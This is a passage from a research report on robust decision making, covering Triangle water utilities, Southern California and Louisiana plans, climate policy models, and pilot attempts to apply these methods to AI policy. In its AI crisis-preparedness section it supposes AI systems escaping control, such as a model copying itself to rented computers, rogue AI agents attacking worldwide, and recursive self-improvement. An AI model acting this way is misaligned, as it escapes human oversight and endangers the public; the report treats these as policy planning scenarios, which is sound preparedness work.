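Four utilities supply water to Raleigh, Durham, Cary and the neighbouring towns of Chapel Hill and Carrboro, in a region called the Research Triangle. The utilities face the same droughts with very different reserves. Cary has the only intake on Jordan Lake, a large federal reservoir. Durham and the Chapel Hill utility also have rights to some of the lake's water but must pay Cary to get it. Raleigh, the largest city, relies on Falls Lake and has asked for a share of Jordan Lake too.

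*Beyond optimality* (Herman, Zeff and colleagues, 2014) tested joint drought plans for the four utilities. Plans that were optimal for the expected future could do much worse after modest changes in river flows or the economy, and the damage was uneven across the region.

Trindade (2019), in *Advancing Regional Water Supply Portfolio Management*, included uncertainties in the search for better plans as well as in the later tests. Trindade then tested each plan against 10,000 sets of assumptions about 13 uncertain quantities, with 1,000 sequences of river flow for each set. The utilities had set the criteria for an acceptable plan. Reservoirs had to stay above 20 percent of capacity in at least 99 percent of simulations, restrictions on water use could occur in no more than 20 percent of years, and the cost of a very bad drought year could not exceed 5 percent of revenue. A plan's robustness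 was the share of the 10,000 sets in which it met these criteria.

| Utility | Best robustness from the earlier search | Best robustness from the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Chapel Hill and Carrboro | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Cary | 86% | 100% |
| Durham | 39% | 85% |
| Raleigh | 18% | 59% |

Each figure comes from the plan that suits that utility best, so no single plan achieves every figure in the column. Gains for Raleigh and Durham often came at Cary's expense, because both cities relied on Cary for water in a drought. Trindade found four compromise plans that kept every utility fairly close to its own best result. However, Raleigh's best plan fails to meet the standard in 41 percent of the tested sets, while Cary's never fails. As with the launch dates, parties can get similar shares of their own best results and still have very different outcomes.

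The plans are adaptive. Every week, each utility takes its current reservoir level and simulates what would happen if past years of river flow occurred again. Its risk of failure is

(past years in which storage would become critically low) / (all past years simulated).

When this passes a trigger, the utility restricts water use or buys water from a neighbour. The search sets the triggers, the contributions to a contingency fund and the insurance against lost revenue. The insurance pays out when river inflows are low, not when a utility imposes restrictions, because a utility short of money could otherwise restrict water use just to collect the payout.

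Trindade used PRIM to find out what made the compromise plans fail. The most important factor was how fast water demand grew, followed by Raleigh's share of Falls Lake. Trindade chose boxes with high coverage and accepted lower density, because the utilities feared a missed failure more than a false alarm.

Herman and colleagues had also found that demand growth mattered more than climate or the economy up to 2025. Slowing it from about 3 percent a year to 2.4 would make the utilities much more robust and reduce the potential for conflict. In Trindade's tests, a reduction of this size allowed the three other utilities to reach 100 percent robustness under several plans, and Raleigh to exceed 80 percent under some. Managing demand reduces what each utility has to give up in a compromise, as faster safety research does for the teacher and the donor.

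### When a partner departs from the plan

A plan can improve the region's results while making one utility worse off. That utility then has a reason to leave, or to do less than it promised. If, for example, Durham delays restricting its customers' water use in a drought, it will need more water from Cary, possibly just when Raleigh does too, and the pipes have limited capacity.

*Identifying Actionable Compromises* (Gold, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem for the same four utilities and found that seemingly balanced compromises can have surprising side effects that damage cooperation. Even modest departures from the agreed actions can widen the gap between the most and least robust utilities. A negotiator therefore needs to know both how well a plan works and how much it depends on everyone following it exactly.

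Lau, Reed and Gold (2023), in *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating Spaces*, worked out how far each utility in the Sedento Valley, a test case for comparing planning methods, could depart from the plan before it became less robust. The utilities differed in how much their partners' departures hurt them, and fast demand growth could widen these differences.

More cooperation may be part of the solution. In a conference paper, *Accounting for human implementation uncertainties* (2026), the same researchers included such departures in the search for plans. The highly cooperative plans they found were more robust for every utility and less sensitive to what the other utilities did. However, the simulated utilities depart from the plan at random, whereas a real utility may do so because it expects to gain.

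Flexible agreements can also add financial risk. *Impact of Inter-Utility Agreements on Cooperative Regional Water Infrastructure Investment* compares two ways for utilities to share a new treatment plant, one with fixed shares of its capacity and one with adjustable shares. Both improve the region's water supply and finances, but adjustable shares expose each utility to its partners' decisions and often leave the utilities in a worse financial position than fixed shares do. An adaptive policy helps people cope with unexpected changes in the weather or the economy, but it can also make them more vulnerable to one another's decisions.

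Gold, Reed and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways*, studied six Triangle utilities and concluded that common ways of defining robustness can cause large, unintended harm to regional partnerships. They recommend checking how fairly a plan treats each partner and how much power the partners have over one another.

Uneven results are common elsewhere. Hamilton, Zeff and colleagues (2022) simulated thousands of possible partnerships to build canals and groundwater stores in California's Central Valley. Only 8 percent could supply every partner for less than $200 per million litres, and only 1 percent could do so in dry conditions. Later work on the valley's Friant-Kern Canal found that a computer search could design partnerships with more water and much less financial risk, according to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's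 article *AI Modeling Delivers More Benefits, Less Risk for Water Partnerships* (2024).

All these successes and failures occurred in a model. In TACC's *Cooperation Rewards Water Utilities* (2022), one of the Triangle researchers hoped the work would help utilities avoid pitfalls in decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The utilities helped set the criteria for success, which suggests that they took the research seriously but doesn't show that they adopted any of the plans. The Triangle studies provide useful evidence about why cooperation breaks down, but no evidence that RDM can sustain it.

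### Southern California's adopted plans

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency treats wastewater and sells imported water wholesale in western San Bernardino County, where it serves about 875,000 people. RAND researchers used RDM to test the agency's 2005 water plan against climate change. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections* (2008) had estimated that by 2040 climate change could raise the area's outdoor water demand by up to 10 percent and reduce its local supply by up to 40 percent.

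The RAND researchers found that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced water imports more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. If the agency could revise the plan as conditions changed, 72 percent of these high-cost outcomes disappeared. More than 80 percent disappeared if the agency stored more groundwater and recycled more water early on, then added conservation and stormwater capture when shortages looked likely.

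Inland Empire Utilities Agency continued its climate planning with the *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019), which aimed to identify local effects and prepare projects that would keep the agency's services reliable. The Metropolitan Water District, which imports water for much of Southern California, has used methods for deep uncertainty since its 2010 plan. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, the district also paid for an RDM test of its 2015 plan, which RAND completed in early 2020.

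A severe drought in 2022 was a harder test. The state could deliver only 5 percent of the water its customers had requested from its main northern supply, and Metropolitan imposed emergency limits on areas that depended on that supply, including the Inland Empire. Low imports were one of the three conditions RAND had warned about, so its analysis had found a real weakness.

It is much harder to tell whether the analysis made the drought less damaging. Someone would have to estimate the shortages and costs the agency would have had under its 2005 plan and compare them with what happened, and no one appears to have done this. The agency might have recycled more water anyway, since imports were becoming less reliable and more expensive.

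The Inland Empire was also a fairly easy case politically. One agency planned for one region, and the customers who paid for new supplies were largely those who would benefit from them. Nobody had to give up a fishery or a legal right to a river for the sake of people elsewhere. The case suggests that RDM can help an organisation improve its own plan, but we can learn little from it about whether a group with a lot to lose would accept the result.

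### Louisiana's fifty-year coastal plan

Some people did stand to lose a lot under Louisiana's plan. The state has lost about 1,900 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s. Levees keep the Mississippi from spreading the mud that built its delta, canals dug for oil and gas let in salt water, the ground is sinking, and the sea is rising. In 2012, the state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority published a 50-year, $50 billion Coastal Master Plan with 109 projects.

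RAND built a planning tool to help the authority choose from several hundred candidate projects. Scientists and engineers first used linked computer models to estimate how much land each project would build or how much flood damage it would prevent. The tool then searched for the best combination within limits on money, sediment and river water. In simplified form, the restoration part of the problem was to

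maximise Σ *landᵢ* × *xᵢ*, subject to Σ *costᵢ* × *xᵢ* ≤ budget,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the state builds project *i* and 0 if it does not.

Officials, rather than the tool, decided how much flood protection was worth compared with land, and how much land in 20 years was worth compared with land in 50. They tried different priorities and discussed the results with representatives of industry, communities, conservation groups and government. Officials could also require a minimum for another goal, such as shrimp habitat, and see how much land the state would have to give up to meet it. They eventually divided the money about equally between restoration and flood protection.

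The legislature approved the plan unanimously in 2012 and approved updates in 2017 and 2023. The state has built many of the levees, marshes and barrier islands the plan calls for. By the first two tests, the plan as a whole did better than anything the Colorado River talks produced, though they used some of the same methods. A budget for more than a hundred projects is easier to agree on than a division of one river, because almost every parish on the coast can expect to get something.

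### The Mid-Barataria diversion

The plan's most ambitious restoration project was the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, south of New Orleans. Engineers would cut a gated channel through the Mississippi levee and send up to 75,000 cubic feet of muddy water per second into the shrinking marshes of the Barataria Basin. Dredging can build a marsh quickly, but the marsh then begins to sink. A diversion builds land more slowly but keeps adding mud for as long as the river flows through it. In a 2022 environmental study, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that the diversion would leave the basin with about 21 more square miles of land in 2070 than it would otherwise have.

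The same study found that fresh river water would do major, permanent harm to the basin's oysters and would also hurt brown shrimp and bottlenose dolphins. It also found that some communities outside the levees would flood more often. The state promised hundreds of millions of dollars for measures such as new oyster grounds, help for fishing businesses and protection for homes. Many fishers still opposed the project. They would lose their catch soon after the gates opened, while the land would take decades to build up.

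Supporters argued that the fisheries would decline anyway if the marshes disappeared. That may be true over 50 years, but an oyster grower who expects to retire in 15 can accept every long-term forecast and still be worse off under the plan.

The state broke ground in August 2023, using money from the settlement over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Plaquemines Parish, where the channel would run, ordered work to stop, and the dispute went to court. Jeff Landry, who became governor in January 2024, opposed the project and told legislators it would damage the local culture. The Corps suspended its permit in April 2025. On July 17, Louisiana cancelled the diversion after spending more than $500 million.

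State officials attributed the cancellation to the lawsuits, the suspended permit, the threat to the seafood industry and the cost, which had risen to about $3 billion, more than double the estimates of the late 2010s. Landry's administration also accused its predecessor of withholding an unfavourable study of how much land the diversion would build. Supporters said this was no reason to stop, and a former head of the coastal authority condemned the cancellation as unscientific. The state said it would instead pursue a smaller diversion and more dredging. In October 2025 it also cancelled a second large diversion, Mid-Breton.

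Better analysis could have helped with the cost. A planning tool that uses one estimate for each project may select a project that is worthwhile only if its estimate is right. Analysts could have calculated how expensive the diversion would have to become before dredging built more land for the same money, and the state could have agreed in advance to reconsider at that point.

The conflict with the fishers arose even though the tool included measures of oyster and shrimp habitat. A total for the whole coast can hold steady while oyster growers in one basin lose their grounds. A separate acceptability threshold for Barataria's growers would have shown the conflict more clearly. But it might also have ruled out every diversion large enough to matter, and the people who would benefit from the land in 2070 could not take part in the negotiations.

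The people who stood to lose from the project opposed it for years while one administration moved it forward, and they prevailed only after the state elected a governor who agreed with them, so their opposition alone does not explain why the project failed. Still, because they had not accepted that loss, they had a reason to keep fighting, and a 50-year plan has to survive a dozen elections for governor.

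For the projects the state built, surveyors can measure how much land exists and engineers can estimate how much flooding a levee prevents. Neither figure shows whether officials chose better projects with RAND's tool than they would have without it. That would require a comparison with a plausible alternative plan, and nobody seems to have done that comparison.

### Climate policies tested in many models

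Climate policy also requires people to pay now for benefits that come mostly later. In *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action* (2019), Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues used a version of DICE, the climate-economy model mentioned earlier, to simulate millions of futures. They varied how fast the world cuts emissions and their assumptions about the climate, population, technology and the economy. They looked for paths to a "tolerable" future, in which warming and economic costs both stay within limits.

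Long-term warming depended mainly on how fast emission cuts grew, despite all the other uncertainties. Rapid cuts would be very costly in the near term and do little to reduce warming soon, so the people paying for them would see few of the benefits. Someone who takes the humanity's welfare stance would still count benefits to today's children, but the full case for rapid cuts depends heavily on benefits to people not yet born. The number of paths to a tolerable future was also falling quickly, even if the climate turned out to be fairly insensitive to carbon dioxide.

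Rennels, Errickson and colleagues reached a similar recommendation by a different method in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). They built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of a model of the cost of cutting emissions, and five models of climate damage. They found the best policy for each structure, tested it in all 100, and ranked the policies by maximum regret.

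The winning policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80 percent of the other candidates take longer, and 30 percent don't reach zero until after 2100. Peak warming under the winning policy is between 1.8 and 2.6 °C, depending on the model, compared with as much as 5 °C across all the policies. If the researchers treat the 100 models as equally likely and maximise average welfare, the best policy reaches zero almost thirty years later. Both calculations use the same models, so this difference comes entirely from the decision rule.

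Fast cuts do well because cutting too little is worse than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes about four times as much average regret, and about fifteen times as much maximum regret, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little.

Most of this asymmetry comes from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. A country that loses 2 percent of its output to warming each year is 2 percent poorer after 50 years than it would have been without warming, while one whose annual growth falls from 2 percent to 1.5 is 22 percent poorer and continues to fall behind. Economists still disagree about whether warming reduces output or growth, but a policy chosen to minimize maximum regret has to guard against slower growth.

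The result may favour fast cuts partly because of the models available. Rennels and colleagues had five quite different models of climate damage but only two versions of one cost model, which differed in when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. A model in which rapid cuts caused a severe economic or political crisis would have increased the regret of the winning policy. They acknowledge that they had too few cost models to explore this properly. Their policies also never change in response to new information, which makes them less realistic than the Louisiana plan, which is updated regularly.

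Neither climate study has much of a track record outside the model. Many governments have promised to reach net zero around 2050, but they did so before the 2026 study and for other reasons. Fossil fuel emissions were still rising in 2025, six years after Lamontagne and colleagues called for immediate action. The United States left the Paris climate agreement for a second time in January 2026. Judged by the three tests, a robust emissions path is still a proposal. The studies also cannot show whether coal miners, or countries that want to grow richer using cheap fuel, would accept it.

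### Changing the ethics as well as the physics

Building a climate model requires an assumption about how much future people matter. Most models use a discount factor, which gives wellbeing slightly less weight for each year it lies in the future. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* recounts that the economist Nicholas Stern chose a factor of 0.999 on ethical grounds, while a common version of DICE uses 0.985. The small difference between these factors compounds over time.

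| Assumption | Weight kept from one year to the next | Weight of a person's wellbeing 100 years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial value | 100% | 100% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 99.9% | 90% |
| Rennels and colleagues, main analysis | 99.5% | 61% |
| Rennels and colleagues, sensitivity test | 99.0% | 37% |
| DICE-2016 | 98.5% | 22% |

Economists also discount future money because they expect later generations to be richer, so that an extra dollar will do them less good. The usual formula is

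discount rate on money = discount rate on wellbeing + *η* × growth rate of income,

where *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Rennels and colleagues set *η* at 1 in their main analysis and 1.5 in the sensitivity test. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, these settings give discount rates of 2.5 and 4 percent. Climate damage of $1,000 a century from now then counts as about $85 in the first case and $20 in the second.

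With the higher rate, most of the policies became less strict, though Rennels and colleagues still found that cutting too little led to more regret than cutting too much. They suspect that a sufficiently high rate would weaken this result. So fast cuts are robust across 100 descriptions of the world and two ways of valuing the future, but this is much weaker than being robust across stakeholders' values.

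Experts disagree about the right discount rate. In a survey described in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, they recommended an average of 2.27 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.62. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) treated the rate as another deep uncertainty. They looked for the policy with the lowest maximum regret across a range of climate models and discount rates, and their results, according to Rennels and colleagues, supported a rate of 2 percent.

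This approach has the advantage that stakeholders don't have to settle their ethical argument first. But it has the same problem as comparing the teacher's loss with the donor's. A given mistake produces a larger regret under views that give future losses more weight, so those views tend to have the most influence on the maximum regret.

In *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties* (2020), Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch argue that planners should examine ethical uncertainty as seriously as physical uncertainty. They use the term "normative uncertainty" for situations in which several incompatible options are each partly morally defensible, or none is fully defensible. It can arise because moral theories conflict, because people interpret an idea such as fairness differently, because society's values change, or because people don't know enough facts to judge. Research can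 help with the last of these. For the others, Taebi and colleagues recommend that people compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and adjust both until they fit together.

Analysts can support this by scoring the same plans under different principles of justice. In an example made up for this report, one flood plan brings two villages benefits of 10 and 2, while another brings them 5 each.

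| Principle | Score for 10 and 2 | Score for 5 and 5 | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 12 | 10 | 10 and 2 |
| Mild priority for the worse off (sum of square roots) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 10 and 2 |
| Stronger priority for the worse off (sum of logarithms) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5 and 5 |
| Best result for the worst off | 2 | 5 | 5 and 5 |

Two people who both want to favour the worse-off village can therefore choose different plans, because they disagree about how strongly to favour it.

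Jafino, Kwakkel and Klijn (2022) compared ways for rice farmers in Vietnam's Mekong Delta to adapt to climate change and found that the ranking of the policies depended on which principle of fairness was used as well as on which future was assumed. On a global scale, a study cited by Rennels and colleagues found trade-offs between meeting a climate target and limiting inequality.

Total scores can hide these conflicts completely. In one of the damage models that Rennels and colleagues used, warming helps cold economies grow. Over several centuries, the calculated gains for countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland became so large that they outweighed catastrophic losses in hot countries. The researchers had to cap the gains at 500 percent of a country's output. Someone who judged policies by the worst-off country would not have needed a cap, because gains in Finland would not have offset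 losses elsewhere.

Comparing principles in this way lets negotiators see which plans several groups could support for their own reasons. But as with the worldviews in the lake study, researchers choose the principles, and the farmers may care more about keeping a way of life or having a say in the decision. Research on ethical assumptions also has even less of a track record than the water and coastal plans. To find out whether such comparisons help, researchers would have to follow a community that used one to choose a plan, and check years later whether the people it left worse off still accepted the choice.

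## Attempts to apply these methods to AI policy

Climate researchers can test one emissions policy in a hundred models, but nobody has a comparable set of models for AI policy. People who recommend RDM and related methods for AI have mostly written about them rather than used them. As of December 2026, no published study appears to use PRIM to find out under what conditions an AI policy fails, or info-gap analysis to measure how much error such a policy can tolerate. Binder and Bostrom's launch-timing models give the best date for each set of assumptions, but not a date that works well across many of them.

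### Proposals for models and plans

An early proposal was to build an agent-based model of AI governance, in which simulated governments, companies, campaign groups and users follow their own rules and react to one another. A computer would then search for policies that do well on several measures across tens of thousands of futures. The proposal's two examples, fairness in AI systems and existential risk, are only rough sketches.

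Under a later proposal for exploratory modelling, which has more practical detail, think tanks would adapt an open-source model to test their own plans, including which officials to approach if China besieged Taiwan. But if they all used the same model, they would probably share its mistakes, and AI companies could use it to predict what the think tanks would do next. Nobody seems to have built either model.

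*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of crisis plans. A public authority would write a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file how they would respond and what would trigger their response. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

The registry would let each party see how the others intend to respond. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they all preferred to cooperate. But Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a company that commits to slowing down bears most of the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

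### Policies scored by experts

Some groups have also asked people to judge policies against several scenarios. *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), started with more than 40 policy options for Europe and kept 20. Its five scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. The 20 options include unified capital markets, pay close to industry levels for AI experts in government, and faster permits for data centres.

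The evaluators scored each option's robustness but also voted for their ten favourites. Options with more votes were more likely to stay on the list, so it reflects the evaluators' preferences as well as their judgements of robustness. The aim was also to strengthen Europe's strategic position, which is only one standard of value. A donor who wants a slow and safe launch might, in all five scenarios, object to faster permits for data centres.

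Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised. They recommend investments, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some unfamiliar design. They separate these from measures that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. They also warn that people can use the danger of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

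In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the AI race, whatever course the technology takes. All three pieces of advice may be sound, but they rest on argument and expert judgement. Nobody has tested the recommended policies against a large set of possible futures to see where they fail.

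### A pilot on government capabilities

In the most detailed attempt so far, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply the principles of RDM to the question of what a government would have to be able to do in an AI crisis. They chose this question because people can answer it without knowing how likely the crisis is. If an AI model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and one agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down.

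The pilot covers four classes of threat. Within each class, the scenarios differ along three axes with two settings each, which gives eight combinations.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have access to the AI | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not recursively improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor does or does not have authority to use the AI this way | AI acts alone or a human approves |
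| AI and biology | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor does or does not have authority to use the AI this way | Few or many have access to the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | Few or many have access to the AI | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fitted a combination, they took the most severe. The US government's National Planning Scenarios had shown the risk of too little variety, because 12 of the 15 involved terrorism and this skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them. Four classes of eight scenarios would make 32, but the paper gives the full matrix as 28.

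A capability pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off AI systems already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters judge, yes or no, whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales.

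Five decision rules turn these ratings into priorities. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Decision rule | What the capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, and cost only money and effort |
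| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Help at least partly, and have no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, led by institutional mobilisation and joint international action. The decisive-only rule was the exception, because coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation passed in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems ranked first with 32 percent.

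If the agreement between rules holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two first steps that need few resources: choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already work. Both steps would probably be worthwhile even if the ranking turned out to be wrong.

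The evidence for the ranking is thin, though. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would require 1,820 assessments from a single rater, each with up to five parts. The team says it holds the specific ranking "lightly".

Some of the agreement also comes from overlap between the rules. Any capability that passes do-no-harm or decisive-only in a scenario also passes no-regret there, and any that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. The five rules are therefore not independent, though overlapping rules can still give different results, as decisive-only shows. The team also weights every scenario equally, so adding more cyberattacks to the library would raise the score of any capability that stops them.

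The number of capabilities without a substitute varied by scenario, which could matter more than the ranking. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with 11 of them might be little better off than one with none. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, and existing institutions could handle more of the work. This pattern is also based on the team's own ratings, but outside experts could check it without rating all 65 capabilities.

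The five rules differ in their attitudes to risk and harm, but they don't correspond to the three value stances. The worst-case rule comes closest to the donor's concerns because it singles out threats to humanity's existence. The teacher has no such reason to distinguish a disaster that kills everyone from one that kills only the teacher. A power to cut off AI systems might also delay a heart treatment by ten years. That delay could be fatal for the teacher and only a minor harm to the donor, but the matrix has one shared scale for side effects. Agreement between the rules is therefore no evidence that the teacher, the official and the donor would agree.

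### Two simulations

In the pilot, people judged how well each capability would work. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a language model for much of this judgement in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, so that a computer could search far more combinations. They studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. Any subset of these could form a policy, so there were 2³¹ (just over two billion) possible policies.

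For each policy it tries, the system rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the policy were in force. A language model tuned to match public ratings then scores how much less severe and widespread the harm seems. An evolutionary search looks for the policies with the highest value of

*α* × reduction in harm − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support,

where *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights that the user chooses. With equal weights, the search picked only a few cheap and popular measures. When reducing harm mattered most, it picked many different ones.

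Unlike the earlier efforts, this study carries out a search with varying priorities. However, it varies the weights much more than the futures, since each harm has only three stories, all set in the United States about five years ahead. Barnett and colleagues also stress that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm. A policy that sounds effective in a story may score well even if it would do nothing in practice, so they suggest using the results to choose which policies to evaluate properly.

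*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closer to the launch problem. An AI company divides its computing power between safety research, serving customers and research into more capable AI. A regulator wants a rule for this division that keeps two promises, a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so the study asks how much productivity the regulator has to be able to count on. In symbols, the threshold is

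*a*\* = inf { *b* > 0 : one rule keeps both promises at every productivity from *b* upwards }.

Below the threshold, no single rule can guarantee both. The study places the threshold between a bound that no rule can beat and the result of a simple rule that works, but doesn't calculate its exact value.

This is a search for one policy that satisfies two different concerns, since the ceiling would suit the donor and the deadline would suit the teacher. The threshold resembles the minimum rate of safety progress that a compromise required in the launch example. But the study assumes the company follows the rule, and it has no measured productivity to compare with the threshold.

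### What a river model has

The Bureau of Reclamation could run its alternatives through hundreds of futures because it had a model of the river that people broadly trusted. In its simplest form, a reservoir obeys the equation

storage next month = storage now + inflow − releases − evaporation.

Engineers can check this against the water level. They also have more than a century of flow records, so they could test each alternative against past droughts. The states disagreed about who should lose water, but they could all read the same gauge at Lake Powell.

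The launch example also uses an equation, in which launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. Nobody has measured launch risk, so nobody can check the equation. More elaborate models have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that some forecasts of AGI depend on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which differ by orders of magnitude. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or test them under other assumptions.

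Forecasters have no record to learn from, because AGI is a one-time event. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. A forecaster who predicts next year's test scores well may still do badly on a question about the next twenty years.

There isn't even agreement on what to measure. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has advanced so much since then that the dates are of little use, but two definitions that sound alike produced answers 69 years apart. Test scores also become outdated, once the leading models score too closely to be told apart. On MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, the leading models'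 scores rose from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023 and then bunched together.

Climate policy is somewhere in between. Researchers disagree about how warming affects the economy, but they have several well-developed models of the effect. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* averages over uncertain parameters within each model and assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. An analyst applying this method to superintelligence would first have to invent most of the models, so the results might reflect only the range of possibilities the analyst could imagine.

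### Rivals who react

AI companies and governments change their plans in response to one another, whereas a river doesn't change its flow because an agency publishes a plan. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, which became a target chipmakers felt they had to meet.

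Strategic reactions matter for the launch date because a developer who waits may not be the one who launches. Suppose a rival has a constant chance of launching first each year. With *k* for the rival's yearly launch rate, *L*ᵣ for the risk of the rival's launch and *T* for the planned delay, humanity's chance of survival is

∫₀ᵀ *k* e^(−(*k*+*d*)*t*) (1 − *L*ᵣ(*t*)) d*t* + e^(−(*k*+*d*)*T*) (1 − *L*(*T*)).

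The first term covers cases where the rival launches before the delay ends, and the second covers cases where it doesn't. As before, *d* is the background extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, and the first developer's launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The figures are this reference's own illustration.

| Assumption about the rival | Humanity's chance with a 9.5-year delay | Humanity's chance with a 39-year delay |
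|---|---|---|
| No rival | 80% | 95% |
| Launches at a rate of 5% a year, as safely as the first developer could | 75% | 82% |
| Launches at a rate of 5% a year, with risk stuck at 50% | 69% | 56% |
| Launches at a rate of 1% a year, with risk stuck at 50% | 77% | 80% |

A careful rival hardly changes the donor's view, because a later launch is still safer no matter who carries it out. A reckless rival reverses that view, cutting the donor's best delay from 39 years to about 10.7 in the third row, which is close to the official's preferred date. The two would then almost agree, but only because the situation had become much worse for both.

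The policy may also change the rival's behaviour. If a long delay came with an agreement that cut the reckless rival's rate from 5 percent a year to 1 percent, the 39-year delay would again be the better choice. If the delay instead encouraged the rival to catch up, the rival's rate could rise.

Researchers have found reasons to expect both risk-taking and restraint in an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fall behind are more inclined to take risks, so a lagging developer might neglect safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Both could be right in different circumstances, but an analyst would need to know which apply.

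A policy tested against rivals simulated by language models could look robust with one model and fragile with another. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that different models reacted differently to risk, to opponents and to being ahead or behind. Presenting the same game in a different but equivalent form could also change how they played.

RAND has studied how people react in crisis exercises and, by Girven's count, has run 52 two-hour sessions based on nine AGI scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A response that suits one culprit could be disastrous with another, so participants wanted better ways to identify the attacker and a detailed plan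 before any crisis. Modellers can use the exercises to decide which reactions to include, but not to estimate how often real governments would choose them.

Reactions are harder to study when some errors are permanent. A water utility that restricts use too late in one drought can act sooner in the next, but superintelligence can't be launched a second time. Mengesha similarly argues that nuclear and public health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of practice, partly from their failures, but that an AI crisis might be too fast or too severe to allow this.

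### Testing a plan without predicting

Defenders of RDM can reply that, as Lempert (2019) says in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the method uses computation to make better decisions, not better predictions. An engineer can find the weak point of a bridge without forecasting the next storm. On this view, a model of AI policy only has to include conditions that people consider plausible, so that the computer can show which plans fail under them.

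The rival example partly supports this. A donor who looked only at the first row of the table would choose the 39-year delay. With a reckless rival in the model, the 9.5-year delay does better once the rival's launch rate exceeds about 1.4 percent a year. The donor can learn this without a forecast, and can then ask the narrower question of whether any developer might have a rate that high. Someone who refused to build a model because nobody can predict rivals would have missed this weakness in the 39-year delay.

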